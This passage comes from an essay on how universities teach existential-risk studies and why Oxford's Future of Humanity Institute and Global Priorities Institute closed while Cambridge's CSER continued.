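| Climate | A summary of a 2018 IPCC report, a paper on why the problem is so hard to solve | A 2023 IPCC report, part of a book by the climate scientist Michael Mann |
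| Whether extinction matters | Matheny's article from *Risk Analysis*, a newspaper essay by Samuel Scheffler | No separate session |

Neither syllabus includes anything by Bostrom, although Stanford students read a chapter from the volume he edited with Cirkovic. Edwards and Luby left the question of whether to prevent extinction until week eight of ten. Holz and Evans assigned two chapters of Ord's *The Precipice*, but for a session on government policy. For their session on utopia and dystopia, they assigned Plato and E. M. Forster. Undergraduates at both universities therefore learn much more about the dangers than about the argument that they deserve priority over everything else.

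The courses differ more in their assignments than in their reading. Stanford students spend the term on one research project. They write an annotated bibliography, then an essay on how a catastrophe could happen and the obstacles to preventing it, and then a final paper. For Chicago's final project in 2021, students made "one modest object that belongs to this future world". The objects included a parody of the children's book *Goodnight Moon* and a set of designs for doomsday bunkers, according to UChicago News.

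### What other departments teach

Matthew Connelly taught existential risk at Columbia as history. *The History of the End of the World*, Columbia University's description of his seminar, includes examples such as the Black Death and colonial conquest, which many people experienced as the end of their world. This partly answers the complaint that existential-risk researchers put every catastrophe in the future. Students also considered how protection against one danger can increase another. For example, nuclear power could slow global warming but make it harder to stop the spread of nuclear weapons (Columbia University). Connelly became CSER's director in July 2023 (CSER, 2023), so a historian led the centre while it prepared its first degree.

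Alex Montgomery's 2023 syllabus at Reed College in Oregon shares its title with Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, but the course is in political science. It covers the precautionary principle, the social construction of risk and the theory of normal accidents, and assigns 1,826 pages of reading for half a credit. Drezner's *My End of the World Syllabus* presents a version of such a course by a professor of international politics. At Arizona State University, emergency management students first study dangers to themselves, then dangers to communities and countries, and finally existential risks, according to ASU News' *Disaster-preparedness course trains students to avoid doomscrolling* (2025).

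The field's own style of reasoning is more prominent in the 2021 seminar *The End of the World*. Its students learned expected utility theory, a version of expected-value reasoning, and applied it to eating meat, voting, going to church and saving the world. They also discussed whether life would be meaningless if humanity were bound to disappear. MIT's *Safeguarding the Future* (2025) is more practical and has several project sessions as well as talks on nuclear strategy, biotechnology and AI.

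Most of these courses are in the United States, but some European universities have offered similar ones. A course for third-year students at Groningen, in the Netherlands, followed *The Precipice* almost chapter by chapter and included a class on effective altruism. Its teacher also taught it to philosophy master's students in Munich. In Denmark, the University of Copenhagen's *Policy and Governance for Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks* focuses less on spectacular hazards and more on exposure and vulnerability, much as Liu, Lauta and Maas proposed. The Danish course draws on a local criticism of the Oxford framework that the Dutch course used, so students who take existential-risk courses at different universities may learn quite different subjects.

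### What students learn

Nobody appears to have published a proper study of what students gain from these courses. The Hagen team plans to examine which skills each of its teaching methods develops, but its first students are still taking the module.

The closest thing to a measurement is an informal test in which the Munich students gave the probability that each of 25 statements was true. The score was the average squared distance from the right answer, so lower was better. Giving 90% to a true statement scored 0.01, while giving 90% to a false one scored 0.81. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. About half of the students did worse than that, and the best scored around 0.16. The test was difficult, and the results cannot show whether the course improved anyone's judgement because there was no earlier test for comparison. They do show that students can still be overconfident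 about the facts after studying unlikely disasters for a term.

Other evidence comes mainly from interviews. In *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (The Stanford Daily, 2020), a Stanford student said that dwelling on the problems could be depressing but that thinking about solutions gave him hope. A Chicago student said that seeing others take the questions seriously made her feel less alone. Holz considers it a major challenge to inform students without leaving them despondent. The students' accounts are encouraging, but they come from people who chose the courses and agreed to talk about them.

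Former members of the Stanford class helped form the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which had about 20 undergraduates by June 2020 and ran a ten-week research programme that summer. Some of these undergraduates belonged to the university's effective altruism group, so the course may have brought together people who already cared about the subject instead of persuading new ones. The initiative has since moved towards AI. SERI's *Courses* lists four courses by the initiative's professors and postdoctoral researchers, and all except "Preventing Human Extinction" are about AI.

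## How the research centres fared inside Oxford and Cambridge

Courses and degrees last only while a university employs people to run them. Donors who pay the salaries can withdraw their money, but they can't appoint anyone. The host department usually advertises the post, interviews the candidates, sets the length of the contract and decides whether to renew it. It also decides who teaches and whom to recommend for promotion. The university has to accept a grant before anyone can spend it, and it can stop a centre from asking for more.

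Three of the field's four main centres belonged to universities. The two at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), have closed, while the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge remains open.

### A large institute in a philosophy faculty

Nick Bostrom started FHI within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy in 2005 with three years of funding. The money came from James Martin, an information-technology entrepreneur who gave the university more than £70 million. According to the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), Bostrom had only three salaried researchers in the early years, and they felt strong pressure to produce work that other academics would recognise. They published 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, some on less relevant subjects that happened to attract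 grants.

Larger donations followed Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the second grant drew on what was then the largest donation in the faculty's history. At its peak, FHI had about 40 staff, including teams working on biosecurity and AI governance. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough's history in the magazine *Asterisk*, reports that the institute had outgrown its faculty and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers.

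The new money came with fewer conditions, so researchers had less need to write for academic journals. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued "peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals", while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. Financial independence therefore made FHI's work harder for its host to judge by the usual standards.

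The faculty still controlled appointments. Sandberg says that FHI found it nearly impossible to hire senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. The insistence on conventional academic careers also kept out some candidates from under-represented groups. Accepting money was slow too. After the funder and the university had approved one small grant, getting it into the institute's account took reading and writing 308 emails. FHI's administrators jokingly called this amount of work "the Oxford". The joke was about the faculty's procedures, but the people they were corresponding with presumably had to deal with many of those emails too.

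In 2020 the researcher Jan Kulveit led a project to forecast the spread of Covid-19, and donors offered to pay to expand it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world. The expansion never happened; according to Ough, accepting the grant proved too difficult, partly because it would have paid for software engineers from outside the university.

### From the freeze to the closure

The faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising funds in 2020. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late that year and says the institute occasionally negotiated exceptions. Much of the £13.3 million grant remained unspent, which Sandberg attributes to the faculty's limited capacity to process appointments and to the freezes that followed. The AI governance team, which had become the institute's largest, left the university in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. By June 2022 FHI's headcount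 had fallen back to its 2017 level.

Senior staff considered four ways out: giving the management to a chief executive, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics and leaving the university. They were reluctant to lose the Oxford name, and none of the plans succeeded. Some suspected the philosophers of sabotaging the move to physics, but Ough offers no evidence of this.

According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, the faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

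The faculty could end FHI this way because its staff were on fixed-term contracts, usually for two or three years. Sandberg defends those contracts because they let FHI take chances on unusual people at a university where it is almost impossible to dismiss anyone. Only about 30% of those hired were offered the chance to stay on. The policy also meant that Oxford would have had to keep few, if any, of the institute's staff.

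### Competing explanations

The faculty does not appear to have published its reasons. When Ough sent Oxford detailed questions, the university replied with the general statement it had already issued. Oxford said it had decided to close the institute after considering the best structures for research, as it regularly does. It praised FHI's contribution to "this emerging field" and said it expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. Nothing in the statement suggests that Oxford had rejected the subject.

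Sandberg blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" but also criticises the institute. He writes that FHI's members "did not invest enough in university politics", several times misjudged how other parts of the university would receive their messages, and kept the informal habits of a small group for too long. He warns that his account is neither complete nor unbiased.

Bostrom puts more of the blame on the faculty. He told Ough that its approach to hiring came from centuries of replacing one teacher of ancient philosophy with another, whereas FHI needed to change direction quickly. He thought the new rules and procedures of 2019 and 2020 served to "throw sand into the gears", and he wished he had closed the institute himself then.

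Some of Bostrom's former colleagues considered him part of the problem. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty against Cotton-Barratt's wishes, and Bostrom thought it set the institute back about a year administratively. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at FHI before becoming CSER's founding executive director, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The university's known complaints were mostly minor, such as staff using Gmail and travelling without risk assessments.

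FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was badly received. A university has good reason to resist a donor who wants to change how it governs its employees, even when the donor's complaint is fair.

Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. This fits Sandberg's remark about the faculty's limited capacity for hiring, and a philosophy faculty could easily struggle to administer a larger body with laboratory-style teams and international donors. It is the most plausible explanation available, but it doesn't explain why Oxford failed to find the institute another home. Nearly all the evidence comes from FHI's side. Ough interviewed many of its former staff, the chair of the faculty declined to comment, and *Asterisk* receives money from Open Philanthropy.

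A public scandal also damaged FHI's reputation, but it came too late to have caused the freeze. In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he had claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and had written out a racist slur. Oxford suspended him during an investigation. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. A few months later, the faculty decided not to renew the contracts. Bostrom says the university told him, when he asked, that the email had not influenced the closure. Oxford has not contradicted him, though the affair probably did not help the staff who were looking for a new host.

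### The Global Priorities Institute

GPI, which Hilary Greaves founded in 2018, tried much harder to meet the standards of existing disciplines. Its philosophers wrote for philosophy journals and its economists for economics journals. Ough calls it "more academically legible" than FHI and cites it as a comparable organisation that had survived the same faculty's bureaucracy.

The Global Priorities Institute's publication list shows that this worked well in philosophy. The institute's staff wrote or co-wrote ten articles in four leading journals: five in *Noûs*, two each in *Ethics* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, and one in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. Several concern decision theory or suffering in general and would interest philosophers who have no view on existential risk.

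GPI's record in economics depended more on outsiders. Its list of papers includes some in *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review*, but these are by research affiliates such as Charles Jones, not by its own staff. These economists already had academic standing independent of the institute.

GPI also held 20 workshops, and it lists 14 places that alumni of its predoctoral programme in economics went on to, including Stanford, MIT, Chicago and Zurich. Economics departments evidently considered these researchers well trained, though they took them on for further training rather than for permanent jobs.

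The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025. It gave no reason when it announced the closure, and neither Oxford nor the donors seem to have explained it since. Open Philanthropy had recommended two grants worth about £2.4 million for GPI's operating costs, on top of support in February 2023. GPI therefore relied on donors for ordinary expenses, but that does not show that it ran out of money. The closure shows that a strong publication record was not enough to make the institute permanent.

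### CSER's new host and its chair

In November 2023 Cambridge placed CSER in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, together with two centres that work on AI. The university's announcement, *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, says that the institute is part of the School of Arts and Humanities. CSER's immediate host is thus an interdisciplinary institute, in the same school as the faculties of philosophy, English and classics.

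This arrangement should avoid some of FHI's difficulties. CSER's director sits on the institute's management board. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor* (2024), the further particulars for CSER's first two lectureships, let the successful candidates also report to another faculty or department, depending on their discipline. A geographer at CSER could have a formal connection with a geography department, whereas FHI struggled even to appoint senior people from outside philosophy.

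CSER's leadership has been less stable. Matthew Connelly had been director for little more than a year when the university advertised for his successor in October 2024. The University of Cambridge's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) offered the job for an initial term of one year, full or part time, and invited Cambridge academics to apply on secondment. The new director would have to raise funds and lead efforts to "secure longevity for the Centre within the University", so Cambridge evidently did not yet consider CSER's survival settled.

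S. M. Amadae, a political scientist with a tenured post at the University of Helsinki, became director in March 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* still described her as the new director in May 2026, so she has stayed beyond the initial year.

The strongest sign of permanence is the Rees Feinberg Professorship of Global Risk. Carl Feinberg, who made his fortune in financial software, endowed it with several million dollars and asked that it also bear the name of his friend Martin Rees, the astronomer who co-founded CSER. In the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*, Rees calls the gift "a step towards establishing CSER as a permanent feature of the University". Investment returns on the endowment pay for the post, so the holder does not need a new grant every few years.

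Cambridge does not appear to have announced who holds the chair. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's 2026 profile *Professor S. M. Amadae* gives her title as director of CSER and does not mention the chair.

An endowed chair at Cambridge can be permanent or can end when its first holder leaves. In the Cambridge University Reporter's *Notices by the General Board* (2024), the board, one of the university's governing bodies, proposed a professorship of global health "in perpetuity", backed by an endowment of about £4.2 million. In *Notices by the General Board* (2026), it proposed a computer-science chair, also funded by an endowment, for "a single tenure". Cambridge's articles about Feinberg's gift don't specify which arrangement applies to his chair.

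The £13.3 million that Open Philanthropy gave FHI in 2018 would have endowed three professorships at £4.2 million each, the cost of the global-health chair. Oxford might not have agreed to create them, and FHI would have had much less to spend on young researchers. But the institute could have had three posts that outlasted the grant, instead of a large sum it was unable to spend.

Donors who fund a post at Cambridge give up control over who gets it. For a professorship of Irish history, the Cambridge University Reporter's *Vacancies, appointments, etc* (2025) lists nine electors: the vice-chancellor's deputy, two people nominated by the university's Council, three by the General Board and three by the history faculty. If a similar board chooses the Rees Feinberg professor, the appointment will be better evidence of academic acceptance than the gift.

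CSER's teaching posts remain temporary. The University of Cambridge advertised a third assistant professorship in early 2026 with funding for three years in the first instance, and in July it advertised the teaching associate's job as "unestablished", meaning that it is not a formal university office. Under the 2024 terms, the assistant professors must also seek research grants. If the degree attracts many students, Cambridge will have a reason to refill the posts when the contracts end, a reason Oxford did not have with FHI.

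### What three cases can show

| | FHI | GPI | CSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy | Since 2023, an interdisciplinary institute at Cambridge |
| Main output | Books, reports, policy advice and journal articles | Articles for philosophy and economics journals | Interdisciplinary research and policy advice |
| Teaching | Doctoral scholarships and a programme for young researchers, but no degree | Workshops and predoctoral training, but no degree | A master's degree, with a doctorate planned |
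| Permanent posts | Fixed-term contracts | No endowed post publicly known | One endowed chair, with no holder announced |
| Position in December 2026 | Closed in April 2024 | Closed in July 2025 | Open |

Teaching and an endowed chair cannot explain how CSER survived its first decade. Its first students arrived in October 2025, when it had existed for more than ten years, and the gift for the chair was completed under Amadae's directorship. The degree and the chair may help CSER to last in future.

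GPI published in some of the best philosophy journals and still closed. This weakens the explanation that FHI's history alone would suggest, that universities tolerate unusual research only if it appears in conventional journals. Without knowing why GPI closed, nobody can say whether the two Oxford institutes failed for the same reason. They also belonged to the same faculty, so they are not independent evidence of how universities treat the subject.

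Universities close interdisciplinary centres in other subjects too. Times Higher Education's *UCL axes ‘utopian’ Institute of Advanced Studies* (2026) reports that University College London decided to disband an arts and humanities research institute in July 2026 because it was not financially sustainable "in its current form". Interdisciplinary centres are vulnerable to closure whatever they study, because most permanent posts and students belong to departments. The Oxford closures are therefore good evidence that the field had not secured a lasting place at the university, but weak evidence that Oxford academics thought the research was bad.

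### Secure jobs elsewhere

Some of the people who led these centres already had secure jobs in ordinary departments. The economist Eva Vivalt writes in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she took leave from the University of Toronto to succeed Greaves and would return each autumn to teach. Connelly came to CSER from a history professorship at Columbia, and Amadae from political science at Helsinki. Julius Weitzdörfer, who started the module in Hagen, is a professor of Japanese studies and East Asian law there.

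These universities had hired them for work in established subjects. Their careers show that scholars in secure positions can study existential risk, but not that departments create positions for that work. Lucius Caviola, who studied public attitudes to extinction at GPI, has since become an assistant professor at Cambridge, though in one of the AI centres that share an institute with CSER rather than in CSER itself. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* lists his field as social science.

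Most of FHI's former researchers had no department to return to. Toby Ord moved to the Oxford Martin School, also founded with James Martin's gift, and works on AI governance. Sandberg joined a new centre for long-term futures research. Many others went to AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. Their work there may have more influence than it had at Oxford, but they no longer train students or sit on academic hiring panels.
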